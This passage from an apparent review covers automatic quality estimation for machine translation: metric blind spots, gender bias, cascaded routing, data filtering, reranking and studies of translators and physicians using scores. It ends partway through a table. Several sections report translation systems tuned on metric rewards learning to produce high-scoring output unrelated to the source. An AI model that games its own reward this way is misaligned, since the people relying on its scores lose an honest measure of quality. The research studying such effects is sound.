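**Fluent additions.** A CoDrift translation starts correctly, then adds content that isn't in the source. For example, "The nurse gave her fifteen milligrams at nine this morning" might go on "and the doctor came by an hour later to check on her". The CoDrift team generated these additions with LLMs, varying their length and how closely they matched the topic. The metrics COMETKiwi, MetricX and ReMedy often gave the resulting translations high scores, though Lavie and colleagues don't report a rate. LLM translators sometimes produce more text than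 the source calls for, so such additions could also occur in ordinary use.

Metrics are usually tested on good translation systems. For MSLC25, Knowles and colleagues used six Japanese–Chinese systems saved at different stages of training, and the earliest produced almost pure nonsense. COMETKiwi, MetricX-25 and UvA-MT all had trouble ranking the worst systems. UvA-MT, Wu and Monz's predictor based on Gemma's token probabilities, scored the nonsense system about as high as the good systems from the WMT contest.

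The likely reason is that the nonsense was repetitive, and a language model assigns high probability to repeated text. Suppose a system writes a meaningless four-token phrase ten times. If the first four tokens have a probability of 0.01 each and the other 36 have 0.95 each, the average log-probability is –0.51. An ordinary translation whose tokens all have a probability of 0.6 gets the same score.

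Knowles and colleagues caution that the metrics scored whole documents from the six weak systems but shorter segments from the contest systems, so the two groups are not perfectly comparable. They ask developers who have not tested a metric on poor translations to say so when they release it.

**Empty source.** The same team paired 40 Chinese strings, from single punctuation marks to full passages, with an empty source. An empty source should have an empty translation, so every string should get a very low score. An entry based on a prompted Gemma 3 27B gave all 40 its lowest score. UvA-MT and Polycand-2, a version of COMETpoly, gave higher scores to longer strings, and some full passages scored near the middle of the range for normal translations.

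These cases also provide some evidence on whether length affects scores regardless of quality. When the source was empty, some predictors gave longer strings higher scores. Another COMET-based entry, rankedCOMET, gave them lower scores, which is more sensible because inventing a long passage is a worse error than adding a stray comma. An empty source is a very unusual input, so the test is a reason to examine how a predictor handles invented text, but it does not measure how the predictor treats long, accurate translations.

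SSA-MTE contains real translations involving African languages by six systems, which people rated for accuracy. Most metrics had a Spearman correlation below 0.4 with these ratings. For translation from Portuguese into Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, the correlation was only about 0.1. chrF, which needs a reference, did about as well as MetricX-25, the strongest trained entry. An operator without references can't use chrF, and the trained metrics offer little improvement over it in these languages.

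### Gender

English often leaves a person's gender unstated where other languages must mark it. A sentence about "the academic" can have a masculine and a feminine Italian translation. If nothing in the source shows the person's gender, both are correct and a fair predictor would score them equally.

*Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 predictors on pairs of professional translations that differ only in the words that mark gender, in up to eight target languages. When the source left the gender open, most predictors scored the masculine version significantly higher in most languages. Most also scored either gendered version above a gender-neutral one. The bias toward masculine forms was stronger in larger versions of CometKiwi than in smaller ones.

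The practical effect depends on the threshold. With a CometKiwi-23-XXL threshold of 0.8 for English–Italian, 75% of the masculine translations would pass but only 63% of the feminine ones. Both sets are human translations of the same sentences, so the gap does not reflect quality. It is probably this wide because many scores are close to 0.8, where a small difference can change whether a translation passes.

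Zaranis and colleagues also tested sentences whose wording reveals a person's gender ("In her thirties, ..."), so only one version is correct. They counted an error when a predictor scored the wrong version higher or scored both the same. The table shows the error rate and how many times more often the predictor was wrong about women than about men, averaged over eight languages.

| Predictor | Error rate | Errors about women ÷ errors about men |
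|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-23-XXL | 7% | 0.87 |
| xCOMET-XL | 10% | 1.81 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 11% | 1.70 |
| MetricX-23-XL | 12% | 1.19 |
| GPT-4o (scoring prompt) | 16% | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B (scoring prompt) | 74% | 1.13 |

By these figures, xCOMET-XL made roughly 13 errors per 100 sentences about women and 7 per 100 about men. CometKiwi-23-XXL was the only predictor that did slightly better on women, although it had the strongest preference for masculine translations of the CometKiwi models when the sentence left the gender open.

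Both tests are necessary because equal scores can mean that a judge isn't sensitive to gender at all. Mistral 7B scored the two versions almost equally when the gender was ambiguous, with an average ratio of 0.996, but it also scored them equally when one was wrong. In a further test, where only the preceding sentence revealed the gender, Mistral gave both versions the same score in 85% of cases and GPT-4o did so in 38%.

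In a further test, the researchers gave the predictors the preceding sentence as context, either in English only or with a machine translation of it. Adding the translation cut CometKiwi-22's error rate from 28% to 19%, but mainly on sentences about men, so the ratio of errors about women to errors about men rose from 0.84 to 6.68. An operator who looked only at the total error rate would have chosen the less fair method. The machine translation of the context may itself have been biased towards masculine forms.

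GAMBIT+ extended the first test to job titles, with sources in English, Turkish and Finnish and translations into 11 languages. Lavie and colleagues report that every predictor in the analysis scored masculine and feminine versions significantly differently. With so many items, even a tiny difference would be significant, so the size of the gap matters more. The average gap was over 100% for UvA-MT and over 70% for rankedCOMET, but under 4% for Polycand and related entries. These percentages depend on how the GAMBIT+ team normalised the scores, so comparisons between predictors are rough. Most predictors favoured masculine versions overall, but they often favoured feminine ones for nurses, midwives and cleaners.

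Polycand's low figures suggest that strong bias is avoidable. *Watching the Watchers* recommends training data with more balanced gender representation, including gender-neutral translations. *FairQE* (2026) proposes a framework of several AI agents to reduce the bias.

### Documents that don't hold together

A translated document can be bad even if every sentence is good, for example if the names or the tone keep changing. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* tests whether human raters and automatic metrics detect this. The researchers took English–Korean translations of 23 documents by nine systems and one human translator, and made mixed documents whose sentences or paragraphs came from different translators. Korean verbs mark the level of politeness at the end of every sentence, and in one social media post the mixed version went from plain to formal to informally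 polite within three sentences.

Ten professional translators rated 18,420 items with ESA. They gave the consistent documents an average of 86.1 and the mixed ones 86.9. They marked about the same number of errors in both, and found no errors in 15.5% and 15.7% respectively.

The inconsistency was easy to notice. In a separate test, three raters saw 102 pairs of passages and chose the one that read like the work of a single translator. They picked the consistent passage 87.3% of the time. The ESA raters didn't lower their scores for inconsistency, even though the guidelines had told them to mark inconsistent terms and politeness levels. The researchers conclude that ESA gives raters no way to record the problem, since they score one segment at a time.

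None of the 14 automatic metrics distinguished the two kinds of document either. Six of them could not have, because they score each segment without the surrounding text. The other eight use more of the document, so their results are more informative. FALCON, an LLM judge that reads the full document and checks nine aspects of its coherence, gave the two kinds average scores only 0.04 points apart on a 100-point scale. Developers can't expect a predictor trained on ESA scores to learn about consistency if the scores don't reflect it.

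The experiment covers one language pair and one kind of inconsistency. It doesn't test errors within a single system's output, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person. More than 40% of the ratings came from only two literary texts.

Length also directly affected the document versions of the metrics. xCOMET-XXL accepts at most 512 tokens, so it cut off most of a long document. Its scores fell to about 0.16 for both consistent and mixed documents, compared with the usual 0.5 to 0.9 for segments. An operator who sent it whole documents would reject good translations because they were long.

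### Small differences between scores

In the same study, the nine translation systems' average scores from reference-free predictors were much closer together than their averages from human ratings. COMETKiwi-XXL's averages spanned only 0.056, from 0.806 to 0.861.

Influences unrelated to quality can distort a ranking when they are as large as the differences in quality. A narrow range does no damage by itself, because dividing every score by ten leaves the order unchanged. But if a system's style raised its average score by 0.01, this would be almost a fifth of COMETKiwi-XXL's whole range.

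The nine systems form 36 pairs, and the table shows how many each metric ordered the same way as the human raters who scored the consistent documents. The counts are calculated from the reported Kendall's τ. Random guessing would match the raters on about 18 pairs.

| Metric | Uses a reference | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order as raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | Yes | 0.67 | 30 of 36 |
| GEMBA-V2 | No | 0.50 | 27 of 36 |
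| MetricX-24, reference-free version | No | 0.28 | 23 of 36 |
| COMETKiwi-XXL | No | 0.22 | 22 of 36 |

With only nine systems, the results for COMETKiwi-XXL and the reference-free MetricX-24 are not significantly better than chance. COMETKiwi-XXL, for example, gave the system Yolu a slightly higher average score than Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.848 versus 0.845), while human raters scored Gemini almost 13 points higher (92.0 versus 79.3).

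## What happens when scores route, filter or select outputs automatically

A predictor that agrees only moderately with human raters can still be useful, because it only has to beat choosing at random or treating every output alike. Researchers test this by using the scores to route, filter or select outputs and then measuring the quality of the result. The test is convincing only if they measure that quality with something other than the score, ideally human judgment.

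### A small translator first, a larger one when needed

Large translation models cost much more to run than small ones but are not better on every sentence. Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Smart, not Hard*, therefore built a cascade in three steps:

1. Tower-v2 7B, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, translates a whole batch of segments.
2. COMETKiwi scores every translation.
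3. The segments with the lowest scores go to Tower-v2 70B, which translates them again. The operator decides in advance what share this will be.

Fixing the share avoids having to choose a threshold, but it works only if the batch is complete before anything is sent on. A live service would have to use earlier traffic to estimate the threshold that gives that share.

A model with N parameters that generates D tokens needs about 2ND arithmetic operations. If both models write translations of the same length, the cost of the cascade relative to using the large model for everything is:

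relative cost = (N of the small model + N of the predictor) / N of the large model + share sent on

Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model translates every segment, COMETKiwi scores the translations, and a 70-billion-parameter model retranslates those with low scores. The 2022 version of COMETKiwi has about 0.5 billion parameters, so if computation is proportional to parameter count, the first two steps take 7.5/70, or 11%, of the computation needed to translate everything with the large model. If 40% of the segments go to the large model, the total is 51%. The cascade stops saving computation when that share reaches 89%. With the 10.5-billion-parameter COMETKiwi-XXL as the scorer, the total at 40% rises to 65%, and the savings end at a share of 75%.

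Farinhas and colleagues tested the cascade on 11 language pairs from WMT's 2024 contest. By MetricX scores, the 70B model was better on average but beat the 7B model on only 43% of segments. The cascade matched the 70B model's average when it passed 50% to 60% of segments to that model. With the smaller predictor, this took 61% to 71% of the computation needed to run the 70B model on every segment. Choosing segments at random did clearly worse, as did choosing them by source length or by the 7B model's log-probabilities, which both gave results close to random.

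COMETKiwi and MetricX were trained on similar ratings, so the researchers also asked people to rate translations of 500 segments into Spanish and Japanese. When the cascade sent 30% to 50% of segments to the large model, its ratings were not significantly different from the large model's and were significantly better than the small model's. The cascade and the large model could still differ in quality, particularly because the test used a strict significance threshold of p = 0.01. Still, this is human evidence of a real saving in computation, which few other uses of QE have.

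*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, a 2026 survey, describes a variant in which the second system edits the first translation instead of starting again, and adds that a system can skip this step when a translation already contains the customer's approved terms.

### Low quality or large improvement?

A low score says that the small model did badly, not that the large one would do better. Suppose the small model gets 60 on one sentence and 80 on another, and the large model would get 62 and 95. A quality score sends on the first sentence and gains 2 points, while sending on the second would have gained 15. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RouteLMT*, write the average quality of the whole system as:

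average quality = average of q(small) + average of z × [q(large) – q(small)]

Here z is 1 for segments sent to the large model and 0 for the rest. The first term doesn't depend on the routing, so the best use of a fixed budget is to send the large model the segments with the largest improvement.

Their router, RouteLMT, predicts this improvement before any translation exists. The small model processes the prompt, and an added layer predicts the improvement from the model's internal vector for the last prompt token. Luo and colleagues trained it on segments that both models had translated, with the difference in xCOMET scores as the target. They then sent 30% of the test segments from a 0.6-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion-parameter model, translating between English and Chinese or Russian. The table shows the average improvement in xCOMET points on a 100-point scale.

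| How the 30% were chosen | Gain per segment sent on | Gain averaged over all segments |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| Longest sources | 9.4 | 2.8 |
| Predicted difficulty of the source | 11.3 | 3.4 |
| RouteLMT trained to predict the small model's quality | 11.8 | 3.5 |
| RouteLMT trained to predict the improvement | 12.1 | 3.6 |
| True quality of the small model's translation | 16.7 | 5.0 |
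| True improvement | 19.5 | 5.8 |

The last two rows need reference translations, so they are upper limits. The argument for predicting improvement instead of quality is sound, but the switch added only 0.1 points overall. Knowing how good the small model's translation was added far more. That favours cascades, but Luo and colleagues did not run one with a reference-free predictor, so it is unclear how much of the 16.7 a cascade using COMETKiwi would have achieved. xCOMET also provided both the training targets and the evaluation, and no person rated the output.

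Sending a segment to the larger model can also make its translation worse. Of the segments that RouteLMT sent on, 8.2% lost 5 points or more, which was no better than random routing (7.1%). In one, the small model left "WA" unchanged in a headline about jails, and the large model wrongly expanded it to Western Australia. Adding a check on the finished small-model translation cut such losses to 5.7%. However, that variant's gain was 16.73 points, exactly the same as for routing by true quality, so the check probably used references too. An operator with a cascade could instead score both translations and keep the higher-scoring one, which requires a second scoring pass.

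### Spending a fixed review budget

The more expensive route is often human review. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, the Pali study by Máté Metzger mentioned earlier, examines how many serious errors a reviewer would find by reading only a fixed share of the translations. Three LLMs each translated 15,493 passages into English, for a total of 46,479 translations.

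To find out which translations were wrong, Metzger had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge 3,000 of them against a human translation. An error counted as major if at least two of the three judged that it materially changed the meaning, for example by reversing a negation. Metzger deliberately included many suspicious cases in the 3,000 and, after correcting for this, estimated that 2.9% of all the translations had a major error.

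The study compared several signals, none of which used the human translation:

- **Source novelty** is high if a Pali passage has rare words and letter sequences, few stock phrases and little resemblance to other passages. It is available before anyone translates the passage.
- **Disagreement** is the distance between the vector for one model's translation and the average vector of the other two.
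- **Back-translation** has an LLM turn the English back into Pali, and a program compares the result with the original.
- **GEMBA** is the average of three LLMs' scores from 0 to 100. Metzger tried a panel of strong models and a panel of about the same strength as the translators.

The table shows the share of major errors a reviewer would find by reading the riskiest 20% according to each signal.

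| Signal | Estimate for all translations | In the 3,000 judged translations |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% | 20% |
| Disagreement | 40.9% | – |
| Source novelty | 48.7% | – |
| Novelty and disagreement combined | 60.6% | 71.0% |
| Back-translation | – | 67.1% |
| GEMBA, weaker panel | – | 79.2% |
| GEMBA, strong panel | – | 94.7% |

The two columns are not comparable, because the extra suspicious cases make the smaller set easier to rank. With the combined signal, the reviewer would still have to read about 11 good translations for every major error found, compared with 34 when choosing at random. Novelty did not help once GEMBA scores were available. Weighting novelty and GEMBA equally lowered the AUC from 0.970 to 0.926, since a rare passage can be translated well.

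The 94.7% is too optimistic because the three models in the strong GEMBA panel had also decided what counted as an error. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, therefore personally labelled 500 translations, many of them chosen to be difficult. Against these labels, the strong panel's AUC was 0.924 and the weaker panel's was 0.789. Reading the 10% that strong GEMBA rated riskiest found only 47.3% of the major errors, compared with 81.6% in the larger set. Most of that drop occurred because the 500 translations contained 91 major errors and only 50 translations were read, so even a perfect signal would have found only 55%. Of the 50 translations read, 43 had a major error.

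GEMBA was much better than the other signals on both sets of labels, though one reader's labels are weak evidence for exact figures. Its advantage also depended on having judges stronger than the translators, so an operator who already translates with the best model available should expect results closer to those of the weaker panel. A compressed version of COMETKiwi was almost no better than chance on the same texts, which is unsurprising because its training data didn't include the language.

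### Choosing the best of several candidates

Most translation models can produce many different translations of one sentence by sampling, that is, by drawing each next token at random according to its probability. Two methods use automatic scores to pick one. QE reranking scores each candidate separately against the source x:

chosen translation = the candidate y with the highest QE(x, y)

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding looks for the candidate that resembles the others most. It uses a reference-based metric u and treats the other candidates as if they were references:

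chosen translation = the candidate y with the highest average of u(y, y′) over all candidates y′

Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and the metric gives 0.9 for A and B, 0.6 for A and C, and 0.7 for B and C. Leaving out each candidate's comparison with itself, the averages are 0.75 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.65 for C, so MBR chooses B. MBR works when errors vary from sample to sample and the right meaning recurs. If most of the model's samples contain the same wrong dose, however, MBR tends to choose an output with that error.

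With 128 candidates, reranking requires 128 scores per sentence and MBR requires about 16,000. One compromise is to keep the 32 candidates with the best QE scores and run MBR on those, which takes 128 + 32 × 32 = 1,152 scores.

Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, measured how the benefit grows with the number of candidates. They translated 960 English sentences into Spanish, Russian and German, drawing 1,024 candidates for each. With 128 candidates, about 60% of the sentences had reached 95% of the improvement available from all 1,024, and the others were still improving.

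An operator could save computation by generating extra candidates only for the sentences that benefit from them. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues generated 8 candidates for every sentence, then up to 256 for some. For MBR, the best predictor of benefit was how much the first 8 candidates differed in meaning. Generating more candidates for the sentences it picked out worked better than doing so for a random selection, but not as well as for a perfect one. For reranking, every predictor they tried was weaker. They measured quality with COMET, which they also used to choose outputs in their MBR experiments, and they caution that the absolute gains may not hold for other metrics.

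### Why a score stops being a fair judge

Selecting by a score changes what the score means. Every score is partly quality and partly error, and the candidate with the highest score is usually one whose error happens to be favourable. Suppose the true quality of a sentence's candidates varies with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the predictor's errors vary independently with a standard deviation of 4. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(9 + 16) = 5. If both follow normal distributions, the best-scoring of 128 candidates will be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, or 13 points. Only 9/25 of that is quality:

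| Candidates | Rise in the score | Rise in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.1 | 2.6 |
| 128 | 12.9 | 4.7 |
| 1,024 | 16.2 | 5.8 |

An operator who reported the predictor's own score would claim nearly three times the real improvement. The real improvement is also measured against an average sample. The usual alternative is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, and its output may already be better than an average sample.

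This calculation assumes random errors. Predictors also have systematic biases, such as towards fluent text or masculine forms, and a second predictor with the same biases won't reveal them. Researchers call the result over-optimisation or metric bias.

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested whether metric bias matters in practice. They drew 128 translations of each segment from Gemini 1.0 Pro and used various metrics to choose among them. Choosing with the reference-free MetricX cut that metric's penalty from 1.16 to 0.35. Scores on other neural metrics also improved, with xCOMET-XXL rising from 82.3 to 84.4 and COMETKiwi-XXL from 76.8 to 78.3, but chrF fell from 57.2 to 49.3.

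People then rated 400 segments in each of six language pairs under MQM, and the same person rated every version of a segment. Choosing outputs with a single metric was generally no better than greedy decoding, and for a few combinations of metric and language it was significantly worse. The table shows the average penalty for two of these pairs, where lower is better.

| Text | Greedy | Reference-free MetricX | COMETKiwi-XXL | Combined metrics |
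|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German news | 1.95 | 3.28 | 3.74 | 2.16 |
| English–German reviews | 3.66 | 2.80 | 4.07 | 2.81 |
| English–German social media | 1.29 | 1.60 | 1.87 | 1.04 |
| English–German speech | 3.59 | 2.60 | 3.83 | 2.88 |
| Chinese–English news | 3.56 | 3.90 | 4.16 | 3.90 |
| Chinese–English reviews | 2.28 | 2.71 | 2.62 | 2.06 |
| Chinese–English manuals | 1.70 | 2.98 | 2.21 | 1.58 |

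Many of these differences are small enough to be chance, but COMETKiwi-XXL's choices were worse than greedy output in all seven rows. Selection tended to improve fluency and harm accuracy. In one case, a seller had said that an item had not shipped yet, and MBR with MetricX chose a fluent English sentence saying it was not in stock.

The last column shows the most successful remedy, in which each metric ranks the 128 candidates and the candidate with the best average rank wins. The combination included neural metrics and simple ones such as chrF, and it was significantly better than greedy decoding across all six language pairs. It works because the metrics have different weaknesses. COMETKiwi-XXL, for example, scored the out-of-stock sentence well below the greedy output. Metrics trained on the same data offer less of this protection.

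Earlier studies found that people preferred outputs selected by a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues think their result differs because translation models have become fluent on their own, so selection has less to improve. Their experiment used a model from 2023 and one rater per translation.

A related problem arises when scores are used to select among different systems' outputs. *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, 2026) used data from a project in which two people produced French versions of about 6,000 English Wikipedia sentences. For each sentence, they could start from any of nine machine translations. DeepSeek-R1's translations were the closest to the final French text, with a TER of 12.4 compared with 26.1 for the next system, but COMETKiwi ranked DeepSeek-R1 fifth on average. It gave DeepSeek-R1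 the top score, sometimes tied, for 23.5% of the sentences and the lowest score for 15.5%.

Selecting by COMETKiwi score would have missed the best system most of the time. The comparison is somewhat biased against COMETKiwi, because TER favours whichever translation the editors started from, and the editors could see the systems' names. But COMETKiwi's scores also tracked quality less well among DeepSeek-R1's translations (a Kendall's τ of 0.33) than among those of OPUS-MT, one of the weakest systems (0.53). This fits the earlier finding that better translators are harder to check. Marmonier and colleagues suspect that the predictors lack the factual knowledge to judge terminology.

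Selecting transcripts is easier to evaluate because researchers can count errors against a human transcript instead of relying on another learned score. The gains Li and colleagues got by using READ to choose among Whisper's candidates are therefore real reductions in word errors. They also chose from only five candidates, which leaves less room for over-optimisation than 128 would.

### Filtering text and audio for training

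Developers of translation models collect sentence pairs from the web, and many of these pairs are mismatched or badly translated. In *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data*, Ibrahim, Li and colleagues propose two checks. The first converts both sentences into vectors and drops the pair if the vectors are too far apart, which removes pairs that are not translations of each other. The second drops the pair if its quality estimation score is too low.

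They then tested which of nine QE models could be trusted with the second check. Most directions have no human ratings, so they had the models score professional translations in 41,412 directions, assuming that a good predictor should score these highly. ReMedy gave the highest average in 39.5% of the directions, but MetricX had the highest average overall, 0.62 out of 1. The 2023 COMETKiwi averaged 0.33 and almost never came first. Each model did better when its documentation listed the target language than when it listed only the source language.

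In 18.3% of the translation directions, even the model with the highest average scored the professional translations below 0.5. A filter that kept only pairs above 0.5 would discard much of the good text in those directions, which mostly involve languages with little text.

The test can rule out a predictor but can't show that one is good, because a predictor that gave every sentence full marks would get the top score. The researchers acknowledge that high scores here don't guarantee that a model will reject bad translations. Their finding that averaging the nine models gives worse results is even less informative, because the combined score, 0.463, is the mean of the nine models' averages and so had to be lower than the best one. They also did not train a translation model on filtered text, which is the test that matters to a developer.

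The Fe-WER paper suggests a similar filter for speech data. This filter keeps the recordings that the existing recogniser transcribes well, so it may remove the accents and noisy conditions that a new recogniser most needs to learn.

### Scores as training rewards

Training a translation system to score well means selecting outputs by score many times over, and the system can learn to produce sentences that no list of ordinary candidates would contain. This problem predates neural metrics. *Removing Biases from Trainable MT Metrics by Using Self-Training* (Stanojević, 2015) described metrics that were trained on human ratings and came to favour long translations. Systems tuned with these metrics produced overly long output that scored well but that people did not prefer. Developers usually fixed this by adjusting the metric's weights by hand. Stanojević instead had the metric label lists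 of varied, unrated candidates and then trained it on them, so that it also learned from the kind of text that tuning produces.

Minimum risk training applies the same idea to neural translators. The system samples several translations of a sentence, and training minimises:

loss = –Σ p(y) × score(y)

Here p(y) is the system's probability for translation y. The loss falls when the system moves probability towards the translations that score best. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) reports that systems trained this way with BLEURT, a neural metric that compares a translation with a reference, learned to produce "universal translations", sentences that get high scores despite being unrelated to the source. The researchers trace them to sentences that were frequent in the training data and therefore easy for the system to produce.

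The result doesn't transfer directly to QE because BLEURT does not use the source and, like most of the other metrics in the experiment, relies on references. For the same thing to happen in QE, a predictor would have to give the same sentence high scores when it is paired with many different sources. That seems possible for predictors that hardly use the source, such as the two audio versions of COMETKiwi that Züfle and colleagues trained, but less likely for the ordinary COMETKiwi.

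WMT's 2025 translation contest allows a rough comparison of the same model with and without tuning towards QE scores. Wu and Monz entered Gemma 3 12B, tuned towards COMETKiwi-XXL scores, as UvA-MT, and the organisers also ran the untuned model. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) lists automatic scores for both.

| Language pair and metric | Untuned Gemma 3 12B | UvA-MT |
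|---|---|---|
| English–Egyptian Arabic, COMETKiwi-XL | 0.529 | 0.637 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic, GEMBA with GPT-4.1 | 67.6 | 73.4 |
| English–Czech, COMETKiwi-XL | 0.583 | 0.637 |
| English–Czech, GEMBA with GPT-4.1 | 74.1 | 82.9 |
| English–Bhojpuri, chrF++ | 27.9 | 9.7 |

In Arabic and Czech, an LLM judge that played no part in the tuning also preferred the tuned model, which suggests a real improvement. In Bhojpuri, an Indian language, the tuned model scored far worse on chrF++, a variant of chrF. The reason is unclear. Output in the wrong language or script would produce such a score, and COMETKiwi might not penalise it, but the tuning may instead have left out Bhojpuri. The two models may also have run under different conditions.

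The organisers warn that their automatic ranking may favour systems that use reranking or MBR, or that trained on the metrics. They tried to limit this by combining two LLM judges, two reference-based metrics and COMETKiwi-XL. They admit that the learned metrics tend to agree, and some teams had used the GEMBA prompt as a reward. For Egyptian Arabic, the combined ranking put Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, first and Gemini 2.5 Pro eighth. COMETKiwi-XL scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher, at 0.658 against 0.552, while GEMBA with GPT-4.1 scored Gemini higher, at 84.5 against 75.0.

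The organisers could afford human evaluation for about 18 systems per language pair, which they chose by automatic score. Human ratings replaced the automatic ranking for those systems, and the rest kept their automatic rank as the official result. A system optimised to score well on the metrics could therefore take a better system's place in the human evaluation.

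## What happens when people and organisations rely on the scores

In the routing and filtering experiments, a program acted on the score automatically. In many workplaces, a person sees the score and decides what to do, and can trust it too much or too little. Over-reliance means following a wrong score, as when an editor approves a translation because the predictor missed its error, or needlessly changes a good sentence because of a false alarm. Under-reliance means ignoring a correct score, as when an editor rewrites a sentence that the predictor rightly rated as fine.

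### Coloured labels for translators

Professional translators can check the output themselves, so a score is mainly useful to them if it saves time. *MT Quality Estimation for Computer-assisted Translation* (Turchi, Negri and Federico, 2015) tested this with four professionals who post-edited an English computing manual into Italian. Each translator first corrected 542 segments without any labels, and these corrections were used to train a separate predictor for each person. An HTER of 0.4 was the boundary between suggestions worth correcting and segments better translated from scratch. In the next 847 segments, half of the suggestions had a green or red flag and the other half had a neutral grey one.

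The translators took 8.1 seconds per word with coloured flags and 9.6 with grey ones. This difference was not significant (p = 0.33), because the slowest translator needed about six times as long per word as the fastest. Turchi and colleagues then adjusted for each person's usual speed and compared pairs of times for the same segment. The coloured version was faster in 51.7% of the pairs, where 50% would mean no effect. This effect was significant but very small. The coloured flags helped most with sentences of 6 to 20 words whose translations needed moderate repair, saving about 0.7 seconds per word.

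A better predictor would not have changed much. The flags matched the translators' later edits about 80% of the time. Even after the researchers removed the segments with wrong flags, the coloured version won only about 56% of the pairs in the most favourable group. Three quarters of the flags were green, so a translator who assumed that every suggestion was usable would usually have been right.

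Turchi and colleagues also checked whether green flags made translators careless. Translators edited almost the same amount on average with coloured flags (an HTER of 23.9%) as with grey ones (24.1%). This is reassuring, but HTER measures how much they changed, and a single missed "not" under a green flag would hardly affect it.

### Highlighted errors

A flag on a whole segment leaves the translator to find the error. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, studied highlights on the suspicious words instead. Of the 42 professionals who took part, 24 did the main task, half of them translating from English into Italian and half into Dutch. They post-edited 64 documents, a mixture of biomedical abstracts and social media posts, which the researchers had chosen to be difficult for the translation model. In each language, three translators worked under each of four conditions:

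- no highlights
- highlights from xCOMET
- highlights based on the translation model's own uncertainty, measured by running it ten times with dropout
- highlights based on human edits, which marked an error as minor if two of three other translators had changed the words and major if all three had

The last condition imitates a very good predictor. If it didn't help, improving the automatic ones would be unlikely to help either.

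None of the highlights made translators consistently faster. After the main task, everyone edited a few more documents without highlights, so Sarti and colleagues could compare each person's speed with and without them. On biomedical abstracts, two thirds of the translators were slower with highlights, and some took twice as long. On social media posts, two thirds were faster, by up to three times. This is probably because translators stop to check terminology when a medical term is highlighted, but can fix a clumsy phrase in a post in seconds.

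The two languages differed in how much people edited.

| Highlights | Italian: text changed | Italian: changes inside highlights | Dutch: text changed | Dutch: changes inside highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | – | 14% | – |
| From human edits | 12% | 45% | 10% | 53% |
| xCOMET | 16% | 22% | 9% | 33% |
| Model uncertainty | 13% | 21% | 11% | 36% |

The Italian translators changed more than twice as much text when they had highlights, while the Dutch ones changed less. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may play a part. The baseline in each language comes from only three people, so a simpler possibility is that the three Italians were unusually light editors, which could explain much of the increase in Italian.

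To find out whether the highlights marked real problems or merely prompted changes, the researchers compared them with the edits of translators who had seen no highlights. Among these translators, the Italian ones were 3.5 times as likely to change text that xCOMET had marked as text it had not, and the Dutch ones were 2.3 times as likely. For random highlights, the ratios were about 1.2 and 1.1. So the highlights pointed to places that needed work, but they also led the Italian translators who saw them to change text that their colleagues had left alone.

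Human raters found large improvements after post-editing in every condition, with little difference between the conditions. Highlights helped most clearly with 13 serious errors that Sarti and colleagues had planted, such as a reversed statement or a wrong number. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these than translators without. Yet most of them said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and several called the highlights "more of an eye distraction". Some said they had started ignoring the highlights and checking every sentence because the highlights missed errors. This is under-reliance, though it is sensible if the highlights miss many errors. Translators' opinions of the human-made highlights were not noticeably better.

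xCOMET also failed as a judge of the finished work. By its scores, post-editing had not improved the biomedical abstracts at all, though the human raters saw a large improvement. A company that used such scores to decide whether human editing was worth paying for would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

### Physicians who can't read the translation

Most people who use machine translation can't overrule a bad score the way a translator can. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, studied 65 physicians who knew no Chinese and had to decide whether to give a patient a Chinese translation. The researchers deliberately picked 28 difficult sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, and Google Translate translated them. Three bilingual physicians judged 13 of the 28 translations inadequate and 9 of them at least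 moderately dangerous.

The participants first judged every sentence without help and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then judged them again with one of two aids. Thirty saw a quality label, and 35 saw Google Translate's own back-translation into English. The label came from COMET-QE and had three possible values: the meaning was consistent with the source, mostly preserved, or only partly preserved.

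Mehandru and colleagues measured confidence-weighted accuracy (CWA). If c is the participant's confidence in a decision:

CWA = average of (+c/5 for each right decision, –c/5 for each wrong one)

A wrong decision lowers a physician's score more when they are more confident in it. A physician who makes one right decision with a confidence of 4 and one wrong decision with a confidence of 2 scores (0.8 – 0.4)/2 = 0.2, or 20 after multiplying by 100.

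The quality label raised the average CWA from 11.2 to 19.6, a significant improvement. Back-translation raised it only from 7.9 to 8.6, which could be chance. Both groups were seeing the sentences for the second time, so seeing them again does not explain the gain from the label.

The order reversed for the dangerous translations. The table shows the share of physicians who decided correctly about some of the inadequate translations.

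| Instruction | Risk of the translation | With back-translation | With quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid ibuprofen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Take two antibiotics, with doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| Resume epilepsy medication | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |

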